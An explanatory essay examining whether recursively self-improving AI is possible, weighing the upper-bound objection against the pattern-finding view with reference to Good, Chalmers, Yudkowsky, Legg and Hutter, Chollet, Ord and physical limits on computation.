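# Is Recursively Self-Improving AI Possible? The Upper-Bound Objection and the View of Intelligence as Pattern-Finding

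## What it means for an AI to improve itself recursively

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an artificial intelligence helps produce a better version of itself, and each gain makes it more capable of producing the next. Writers on AI have speculated about RSI since the 1950s and still disagree about whether it is possible. Some argue that it is impossible because intelligence has an upper bound. Others argue that intelligence is the finding of patterns and that a machine can look for patterns in its own design as it can anywhere else, so nobody can rule out a self-improving system, even one that starts below the human level.

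Neither view has a single founding text. Both appear in essays and forum debates, usually in a few sentences and seldom with their premises stated. A similar scepticism appears in older academic work. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that the idea of an AI learning and improving itself indefinitely had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy" after half a century of failed attempts to build such an AI.

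### Good's argument and the seed AI

Most discussions of recursive self-improvement start from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

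The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the steps in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. The machine is then better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The chain continues only while a more intelligent machine can still be designed, and the reasoning doesn't establish how large each step is. Much of the later dispute is about these two questions.

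Good's machine begins above the human level. In an earlier piece, Good (1962) had imagined engineers starting lower, with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would scale it up at greater expense to the level of a baby, and then, for a little more money, to that of a "baby Newton". They would teach this last machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. People do all the work up to that point, so the lizard-level machine does not improve itself.

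The idea of a machine that joins in much earlier came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he gave the name "seed AI" to an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The AI at the start of any such process is called the *starting system* here. Yudkowsky expected it to be weak at first, able to work only on small parts of itself and only where programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. He also denied that the method could create intelligence from an unintelligent core, since the benefits begin only once there is some intelligence to use. On his view, a starting system can be well below the human level but must already have some intelligence.

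### Improving once and improving the improver

Self-improvement without recursion is already common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator. An *evaluator* is whatever scores a candidate change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a learned judge or a person. The narrower sense, in which the system itself must get better, is the one that matters for the dispute. A chatbot that corrects a draft and retains nothing from doing so has improved the draft but not itself.

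The evaluator belongs in the definition because "better" has no obvious meaning for a general-purpose system. As the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out, a change that helps such a system in one domain may hurt it in another. His *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) also gives an example of a program that improves itself but soon stops improving. An optimising compiler translates source code into machine code and looks for ways to make the result run faster. Given its own source code, it produces a faster copy of itself. The copy applies the same optimisations more quickly, so compiling the same source again adds little. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass yields a gain of perhaps 20 percent, the second 3 percent, and after a few more the gain is zero.

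Suppose a program that writes and revises code can also edit the code it runs on, and it adds a routine that traces a failed test back to the faulty line. The routine helps with every later programming job, including revising the program itself, so the next revision is better than it would have been without the routine. Chen and colleagues list existing agents that rewrite their own code, among them Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. But rewriting code does not make a process recursive unless the gains also improve the ability to make further gains.

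Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, proposes testing for this by giving the process a gain from outside and seeing whether its rate of improvement rises. For example, a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year now earns $100,500 a year, and spending a windfall does not change that. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his holdings after t years are worth $100,000 × 1.04^t, and investing a windfall raises all his later income. The self-optimising compiler is like the man with one bond.

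A feedback loop can also be weak. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain Intel's chips, and Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years in the future would shorten their eighteen-month cycle by about a month. If the engineers were software running on the chips, hardware six doublings better would speed up their work 64 times. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Intel, and one commenter objected that engineers could not simulate modern chips on ten-year-old machines, which would make the loop stronger than he thought. They disagree about how strong the feedback is, which is an empirical question.

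Some writers define RSI more strictly than this. Yampolskiy says a truly recursive system "gets better at getting better", escapes diminishing returns and is open-ended. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" RSI for a system that also changes the criteria of improvement, with no fixed external standard, and they find that nearly all published work studies something more bounded. The broader definition requires only that each gain increase the system's capacity to make the next. A gain can then be smaller than the one before it and still count, because the remaining problems may have become harder, provided the system could not have done as well without the earlier gain.

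An *intelligence explosion* is one possible outcome of RSI, in which capability rises rapidly and far beyond its starting level. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes three outcomes by analogy with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is well below one, so that each unit of improvement leads to much less than one further unit, the process dies away, which he calls a "fizzle". If k is slightly above one, the result is a steady "combustion" like that already seen in economic growth. He reserves "explosion" for cases where k is well above one and the returns come quickly.

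### Four claims that need separating

"AI can improve itself recursively" can mean any of the following:

1. RSI can occur at all.
2. RSI can be sustained over many rounds.
3. RSI can carry a system past the human level.
4. RSI can go on without limit.

The last claim is by far the strongest, and the first does not entail any of the others. For example, the code-writing program might use its new routine to find one more improvement that it would otherwise have missed, and then find nothing more. This would still be RSI, even though it stopped after two rounds.

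A long run of improvements also does not guarantee a large total. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a sequence in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the halving continues forever, the gains compound to only about 21 percent. On a scale where such ratios make sense, a system that started at half the human level would keep improving forever but never get much beyond three-fifths of the human level.

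An AI does not need to improve itself forever to pass the human level. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, and the process could stop there. In his formal version of the argument, Chalmers notes that the capacity has to amplify itself only for as many generations as it takes to reach the target. He also grants that the laws of physics rule out indefinite growth. So even if RSI cannot go on without limit, it might still occur, last for many rounds and pass the human level.

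*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that artificial general intelligence may reach at least a mild form of superintelligence without RSI, so a proof that RSI is impossible would not show that machines must stay at or below the human level.

### The two arguments in premise form

The upper-bound objection, in its simplest form, runs:

1. Intelligence has a maximum.
2. RSI requires that intelligence have no maximum.
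3. Therefore RSI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is easier to dispute than the first. It is nearly true by definition if RSI has to be open-ended, as in Yampolskiy's strict sense. Yet Yampolskiy also classifies RSI software by the number of improvements it can achieve, starting with a single fundamental one, and allows that some bound may limit every such system to a finite number of rewrites. That classification would make little sense if a finite process could not be RSI. On this wider definition, the second premise is false. The case of the 49 generations shows that a system can improve a long way towards a maximum, with each gain helping to produce the next, and then stop.

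If its first premise is true, the upper-bound objection refutes only the claim that RSI can continue without limit. Any stronger conclusion would require showing where the maximum lies, not just that one exists. A maximum at the level of the starting system would prevent RSI from beginning, and a maximum at the human level would prevent any machine from passing that level, by RSI or any other route.

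The pattern-finding reply comes at the matter from the other end:

1. Intelligence is the finding of patterns.
2. The ability to find patterns comes in degrees.
3. A system can apply this ability to its own design.
4. Therefore a self-improving system below the human level cannot be ruled out.

This conclusion concerns only what is possible, not how far such a system would get. Chalmers accepts something close to it. He writes that in principle the recursive path need not start at the human level, and that a much less intelligent system that could improve itself would set off the same mechanism. But he adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this capacity, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent has it. His theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody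 had implemented one when Chalmers wrote.

His caution points to the weakness in the reply. A spam filter finds patterns in e-mail, but running it on its own source code would not enable it to write a better spam filter. The premises show that a system can try to improve itself. To succeed, it must also be good enough at finding the patterns that affect its own performance, and how good actual systems are at this is an empirical question.

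The two arguments conflict less than their supporters suppose. Someone could believe both that intelligence has a maximum and that a system far below it could improve itself for many rounds. The arguments contradict each other only if the objector puts the maximum close to the starting system's level, or if the defender of RSI claims that improvement can continue forever.

### Three things that "it will hit a limit" can mean

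Chalmers lists the possible obstacles more carefully. He gives three reasons, which he says overlap, why a capacity might fail to amplify itself, and calls them "structural obstacles". He distinguishes these from other obstacles, such as disasters or a decision not to build the machines. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

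*Limits in intelligence space* means that "we are at or near an upper limit". A maximum far above the human level would not be an obstacle of this kind. Chalmers finds a nearby limit implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach one. This is a judgement of likelihood, and it does not rule out a higher limit.

*Failure of takeoff* could occur however high the upper limit on intelligence is. On this view, more intelligent systems are possible, but humans lack the ability to create them. One could raise the same doubt about a starting system at any level of intelligence. Chalmers answers that people can already write programs and have some reason to expect that they can emulate a brain and then improve on it, though he offers this only as a prima facie case.

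Under *diminishing returns*, people can create systems more intelligent than themselves, but the increases shrink from there, perhaps to nothing. RSI then occurs and may carry a system past the human level, though possibly not far. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious of the three. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed, as between Turing, who gave the world the computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance. One comparison between human beings is weak support for a rule about successive generations of machines. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other defenders of a rapid rise to superintelligence rely on growth assumptions for which they have too little support. He is criticizing the claim that there will be a rise of several orders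 of magnitude in a short time, so a reader could accept his criticism in full and still expect RSI to occur.

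## Whether intelligence is a quantity with a maximum

The upper-bound objection assumes that intelligence has a maximum. Whether it does depends on what one measures. Some measures have a maximum only because their designers built the scale that way, and others have none. Four measures cover most of what people have in mind: IQ, the share of a test solved, and two proposed by AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" and François Chollet's efficiency at acquiring skills.

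### IQ and test scores

An IQ score expresses a person's rank within a population. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation at 15, so a person who scores 130 does better than about 98 percent of people. The highest possible score therefore depends on the size of the population. If scores follow the bell curve all the way out, the best of eight billion people would score about 195 and the best of eighty billion about 200. This ceiling has no bearing on how well a mind could reason. An AI that outperformed everyone would rank first, but its rank would not show by how much. Yampolskiy writes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that the science of testing intelligence above the natural human range, which he puts below IQ 200, is in its infancy.

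A test score cannot exceed 100 percent, but that maximum comes from the choice of questions. Two programs that correctly answer all fifty questions on a school arithmetic test get the same score, even if only one of them can also prove new theorems. On a harder test, their scores would differ.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence for any machine, without reference to people. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, but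 if they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Seemingly any game, puzzle or problem fits this framework, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns the reward.

To reach a single number, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many of these, so the environments cannot all count equally, and simpler ones count for more. The yardstick of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

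K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, a fixed general-purpose computer that runs the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long string of random coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. No algorithm can compute K for every string, but K can be approximated.

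The preference for simplicity follows Occam's razor, the rule of favouring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests accept only 10, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that people already regard using the razor as part of intelligence.

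The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

where

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, a rule that fixes the probabilities of the next observation and reward;
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
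- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's description;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit, so that an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action has worked best after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

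The score Υ has a maximum by definition. No agent can collect a total reward of more than 1 in any environment, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter capped the reward to keep the sum finite and to avoid choosing how heavily to discount rewards in the distant future. If they had set the cap at 10, the upper limit would be ten times as high, but every agent would behave the same way.

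The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal from Hutter's earlier work. At each step it weights every environment that fits its history by simplicity (a prediction method called Solomonoff induction), calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, and takes the best. AIXI necessarily scores highest because its rule maximises the same sum that defines the score. Nobody can build it, because it would have to compute K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the measure itself is only "asymptotically computable", so a practical test can only approximate it.

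The choice of reference machine also affects which agent has the highest universal intelligence. Changing the machine alters the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by at most a constant, because a translator program of fixed length lets one machine imitate the other, but the ranking of agents can change much more. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI built for one machine and scored with another can come arbitrarily close to the minimum score, while any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Requiring a "natural" machine that needs only a short translator doesn't settle the choice because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, one then has to say which machine the translator should be short on. Universal intelligence therefore always has a maximum, but nobody has yet found a principled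 way to choose the machine that determines which agent attains it.

Other critics object to the weights given to environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below.

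### Whether a bounded score rules out an explosion

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter considers what his own measure of intelligence implies for an intelligence explosion. He writes that the existence of a maximally intelligent agent would "at face value" make an explosion impossible. His example is a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games, where a program can learn the optimal strategy by playing against itself. After that, nobody can behave more intelligently, however fast computers become. Players who reach such a bound can differ only in their speed and the information they have.

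Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a computer that could do this for chess, but probably not for Go. Players can therefore keep getting closer to the bound without reaching it. He then supposes that the optimal program has intelligence 1 and that the best program at time t has intelligence t. As t approaches 1, intelligence rises toward a finite maximum. Rescaling intelligence to 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, keeps the programs in the same order but makes their scores grow without limit. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at t.

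Hutter does not conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible in the real world. He suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which ones survive or hold power, much as split seconds decide a race, though he calls this analogy weak. The suggestion is easier to believe because simple environments dominate the score, so an agent could become far better at handling complex ones while its Υ hardly changed. Humans might also score so low that the rise above their level would look like an explosion to them. In that case the bound would leave room for an explosion and rule out only what Hutter calls an intelligence *singularity*, meaning infinite intelligence in finite time.

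### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent performs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes to measure how efficiently a system learns to perform, on the ground that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. In outline, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

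to a system's intelligence. Skill is the score the system reaches after training. Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system contained at the start, and experience is the amount of relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest program that did perfectly in training would supply. Chollet defines all the quantities except skill by means of Kolmogorov complexity. He then averages over possible courses of training and over a chosen set of tasks, each weighted by how much it matters to whoever is measuring. Take two systems that both begin with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill at the same task. If one needed experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, the denominators are 0.5 and 1.0, and the quicker learner counts as twice as intelligent on that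 task.

This measure probably has a maximum, set by the available information rather than by the formula, whose denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. A system that starts with almost no relevant information and receives almost none can find the solution only by luck, so for a given set of tasks there should be a best possible learner, one that wastes none of the information it has. Chollet has since called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in a post that the blogger Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. In the same post, Chollet dismisses talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 and compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller.

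Towell accepts that intelligence has a bound but denies that the bound is general. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no algorithm is best across all possible problems, so a learner can be optimal only for a particular distribution of problems. In his paper, Chollet is closer to this view than the image of the ball suggests. He ties every score to a chosen scope of tasks, rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale, and sees no prior reason to treat human efficiency as the upper limit.

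A limit on how efficiently a system learns is also different from a limit on what it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Chollet's comparison as one of "data efficiency rather than ceiling performance". A perfectly efficient learner would keep acquiring skills as long as it received new experience, even though its intelligence in Chollet's sense would have stopped growing. A maximum on intelligence in this sense therefore does not imply that machines will stop gaining abilities.

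Not everyone accepts efficiency as the definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Legg and Hutter leave the efficient use of computing resources out of their definition. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does reward learning quickly from data, so they are closer to Chollet on that point.

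*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) uses energy instead of data in the denominator. It divides the useful structure a system gains by the work the system dissipates in gaining it, and relates this ratio to the Landauer bound, the least energy that thermodynamics allows for erasing one bit. Any maximum of the ratio would come from physics. But the ratio is zero for a trained system that has stopped learning, and the paper states that such a system still has some intelligence.

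### The same progress on different scales

People who agreed on what to measure and how to rank every AI system would still have to decide how to assign the numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks this problem is much less widely recognised than the lack of a shared definition. He uses the example of Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess computers have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

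A gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points in each period, and if one ignores draws, its record looks like this:

| Period | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

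Progress over the same games appears steady when measured by Elo, accelerating when measured by the odds, and nearly stopped against a ceiling when measured by the chance of winning.

Reliability behaves in the same way. A system that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks fails on average once in 10. At 99 percent it fails once in 100, and at 99.9 percent once in 1,000. The success rate approaches a bound of 100 percent, while the mean number of tasks between failures grows tenfold at each step and has no bound. Hutter applied the same conversion, 1/(1 − success rate), to chess. He thought the bounded version more natural, but that depends on what the ability is for. If a job consists of 100 tasks in a row and one failure ruins it, the three systems complete it about 0.003 percent, 37 percent and 90 percent of the time.

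Ord compares an infinite mean time between failures to a "coordinate singularity" in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained such an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that their coordinates had produced it. Similarly, when the mean time between failures goes to infinity, the success rate has reached 100 percent, which is neither impossible nor paradoxical. Ord adds that the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, a popular measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures.

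Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so if one grows without limit, the other does too, and choosing between them cannot create or remove a ceiling. Switching from either to the chance of winning can, because a chance cannot exceed 100 percent. The ranking of performances stays the same on all three scales, so a performance that nothing could beat is still the best whether it is written as 100 percent or as infinity.

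### Solved games and the supply of further tasks

Solved games, such as Yampolskiy's example of checkers, are the clearest case of a best performance in this sense. Once a program has the optimal solution, its performance cannot improve, even with more intelligence. This maximum depends on the goal, though not on any scale. A player who never loses is perfect by one standard, but a player who also sets traps for weaker opponents will win more often.

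Reaching the maximum in checkers doesn't limit performance in chess, poker or engineering. A general-purpose system could keep improving until it reached the best possible performance at every task that counts, and there may be infinitely many such tasks. Legg and Hutter's set of environments is infinite, with no upper limit on complexity. Their score stays below 1 because the weights shrink as the environments become more complex, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. An agent could keep mastering harder environments forever while its score approached a fixed number.

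A collection of tasks also has no single best performer until someone decides how much each task counts. If no program can be best at both chess and poker, to use Yampolskiy's example, then which program has the "maximum" intelligence depends on how much weight each game is given.

### Which bounds are facts about the world

A bound is a fact about the scale if renumbering can remove it without changing what any system does. The upper limit of 1 on universal intelligence is such a bound, as is the levelling-off of a success rate near 100 percent. The top of the IQ scale depends on the number of people. A fixed task such as checkers can have a best possible performance, and this is a fact about the world, or at least about mathematics. Once the environments and their weights are fixed, it is also a fact that some agent exists that no other can beat on average, though for universal intelligence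 nobody can build that agent. A limit on how much a learner can extract from given data would be equally real, but it would not limit what the learner might do with more data.

It is therefore easy to give intelligence a maximum by choosing a suitable measure, but such a maximum doesn't limit what machines could come to do. To establish that kind of limit, the objector has to name something that no system could do, however intelligence is measured. Ord gives the modest example that even an optimal reasoner can lose a game that favors its opponent.

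## The upper-bound objection and the limits it rests on

*Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, a blog post, puts the upper-bound objection in everyday terms. It cites the speed of light as a limit on any system and suggests that there may be only a finite number of things to know. Its evidence about machines comes from chess. The top human players seem to stay below an Elo rating of about 3,000. Computers overtook them, then began to improve more slowly somewhere above 3,500. The post predicts that computers in general will "hit a limit similar to ours, but at some multiple beyond us".

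Even in this example, the limit is well above the human level. A lead of 500 Elo points means odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of the engine. If intelligence in general worked like chess, it would have a limit, but machines would far surpass people before reaching it. A limit can stop self-improvement early only if it is close to where the process starts.

### A maximum does not rule out RSI

The objection's first premise, that intelligence has a maximum, is certainly true for a computer with a fixed amount of memory. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so it can hold at most 2⁸¹⁹² different programs, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. However people agree to score those programs, at least one has the highest score. Programmers improve software on fixed hardware all the time despite this limit, and the limit would not prevent a program from making the improvements itself, generation after generation, until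 it reached the best program.

Yampolskiy, who collected many of the arguments for limits in 2015, treats an upper limit on intelligence as the point where RSI would end. If there is such a limit, he argues, different self-improving systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then shorten their code to run faster, and may all arrive at the same program. This "RSI Convergence Theory" assumes that RSI is possible even if intelligence has a maximum. He also judged that we were probably very far from any upper bound, so a finite process could still produce what would look to us like superintelligence.

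### The repaired objection

Someone who accepts all this can repair the objection by adding a claim about distance:

1. There is a highest level of intelligence that a machine could reach.
2. The starting system is already close to that level.
3. A system close to the highest level has little left to gain, however good it is at improving itself.
4. Therefore RSI stops soon after it starts.

Premise 3 holds only if the remaining gains are small in their practical effects, including their effect on the system's ability to do AI research. A small distance on one scale can be a large one on another. For example, a small increase in an already high success rate can greatly lengthen the time between failures.

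The objection depends mostly on premise 2. *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), another blog post, argues cautiously for something like it. The post grants that there is no reason to think human brains are as intelligent as anything can be, but points out that nature contains no example of anything orders of magnitude more intelligent. It suggests that any system with the complexity and capacity of a brain may have to make trade-offs that limit its intelligence.

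The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also thinks that limits might emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. He draws an analogy with Dunbar's number. Among primates, species with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and the correlation implies that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. But this is a poor model for a fixed maximum, because if the correlation reflects a causal link, a larger brain would have a higher limit.

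Walsh does not claim to know where the limits are. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near a limit, or that any limit must lie far beyond it. He expects machines to reach superhuman intelligence, which in 2016 he put 30 or 40 years away, but he doubts that runaway exponential growth will follow. His argument therefore leaves premise 2 open.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that limits definitely exist but may be too far off to affect whether improvement looks like an explosion. He added that physical constants might change, perhaps faster than intelligence improves. This second point adds little, because physicists have no accepted evidence that constants such as the speed of light are drifting, and if the limits are as distant as he suggests, his reply holds even if the constants are fixed.

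A system that starts below the human level has room to improve at least to that level, because people have already reached it. Unless such a system starts out almost human, premise 2 would require a maximum below the level people have reached. For a system that starts at the human level, the premise requires a maximum close to that level. Evidence about brains, and about tasks at which machines have already passed people, bears on whether such a maximum exists.

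### Six ceilings

The upper-bound objection can rest on limits other than those of intelligence itself. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six kinds of ceiling at which an AI's capability might level off. Ord does not estimate how far away they are, so the last column below gives only a rough indication of their distance.

| Ceiling | What would stop progress | How far off it might be |
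|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner has to experiment to gain knowledge and cannot predict everything | Depends on the task: already reached in checkers, unknown in science |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best hardware and algorithms still need matter and energy | Very far, to judge by the physical limits on computation |
| Hardware paradigm | Silicon chips reach their best design | Possibly near |
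| Algorithmic paradigm | Neural networks reach their best design | Unknown |
| Training data | The available data lack what a skill requires | Possibly near for some skills, further off for others |
| Early stall | The starting AI has a weakness that it cannot overcome | Anywhere, including the first step |

The ceiling on intelligence per unit of resource matters because resources are hard to expand beyond a certain point. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and growth beyond the solar system would be slow. If a mind using the whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one using a single star, Ord expects that reaching that level would take a long time. But a system using anything like the output of a star would already be far beyond present AI.

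The ceiling on silicon chips is much closer. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, improvement in chips has already stalled or will soon reach fundamental physical limits, depending on the measure of performance. A self-improving system could develop another kind of hardware, but that might be slow. As an example of a feedback loop that takes decades, Ord gives the development of a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the current method of printing chips.

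Nobody knows how to calculate the best performance a neural network could achieve with a given amount of computing. Ord suggests that even an optimal one might perform far worse than some other kind of algorithm. If so, a starting system might be close to the best possible neural network but far from the best possible algorithm, and it could keep improving only by inventing a different kind of algorithm.

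With training data, the distance probably varies from skill to skill. Ord points out that existing data contain little about what people find hard to put into words or the context in which they act. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check automatically, and he thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. A system can generate endless practice in arithmetic, but not in judging whether a patient is hiding something from a doctor. Even writers who expect superintelligence allow for obstacles. *But won't we run out of data*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that AI techniques might still hit "some sort of wall" first.

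Self-improvement could stall early even if much better systems are possible. Ord mentions that a system might struggle with its own growing size or complexity and stop improving before it reached any kind of optimum. A familiar small-scale example is a large program that becomes harder to change with each new feature.

Only the ceiling on intelligence itself is a maximum in the original objection's sense. The other limits depend on something that might change, such as the kind of chip or the supply of data. They are therefore more plausible, but they support a weaker conclusion. If silicon is the obstacle, RSI stops until somebody, or the system itself, finds an alternative.

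These lower ceilings also count against some claims on the other side. Ord criticises the tacit assumption that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, which leads people to model the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. And if one process stops for lack of data and another because of its hardware, they may end at different levels, contrary to Yampolskiy's convergence theory.

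### How much computation physics allows

Yampolskiy's 2015 case for limits begins with hardware. All software runs on hardware, and physics limits hardware's speed, storage and energy use. More complex systems have more parts and so need more matter. He concludes that the matter in the universe is a "definite theoretical upper limit on achievable intelligence", though one we are obviously far from reaching, and he leaves the figures to physicists.

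One of these figures comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a paper from 2000, explains why. At the level of fundamental physics, two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state, so the information in a bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, entropy rises and the computer gives off heat. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

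E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The human brain uses roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, a device with the same power supply could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. At body temperature the limit is about 3 percent lower.

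For comparison, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. He counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He thinks 10¹⁵ would probably be enough, and sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create, and Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

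Bit erasures and FLOPs are different units. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 64 bits of input and leaves 32 bits of output, so a circuit that discards the inputs erases about 32 bits, plus any intermediate results it discards. If each FLOP required 1,000 erasures, the brain's 20 watts would support only 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs a second. Carlsmith uses the brain's power consumption to put an upper bound on the FLOPs a computer would need to do the same work. This works only if the brain erases at least one bit for each of those FLOPs. He thinks the bound is probably correct but does not consider the method airtight.

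Computers might also erase far fewer bits than they do now. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses nothing because its output reveals its input. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with steps that are reversible in this way. Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasing bits rather than to computation itself, although Lloyd notes that a real machine would still have to erase bits to correct its errors.

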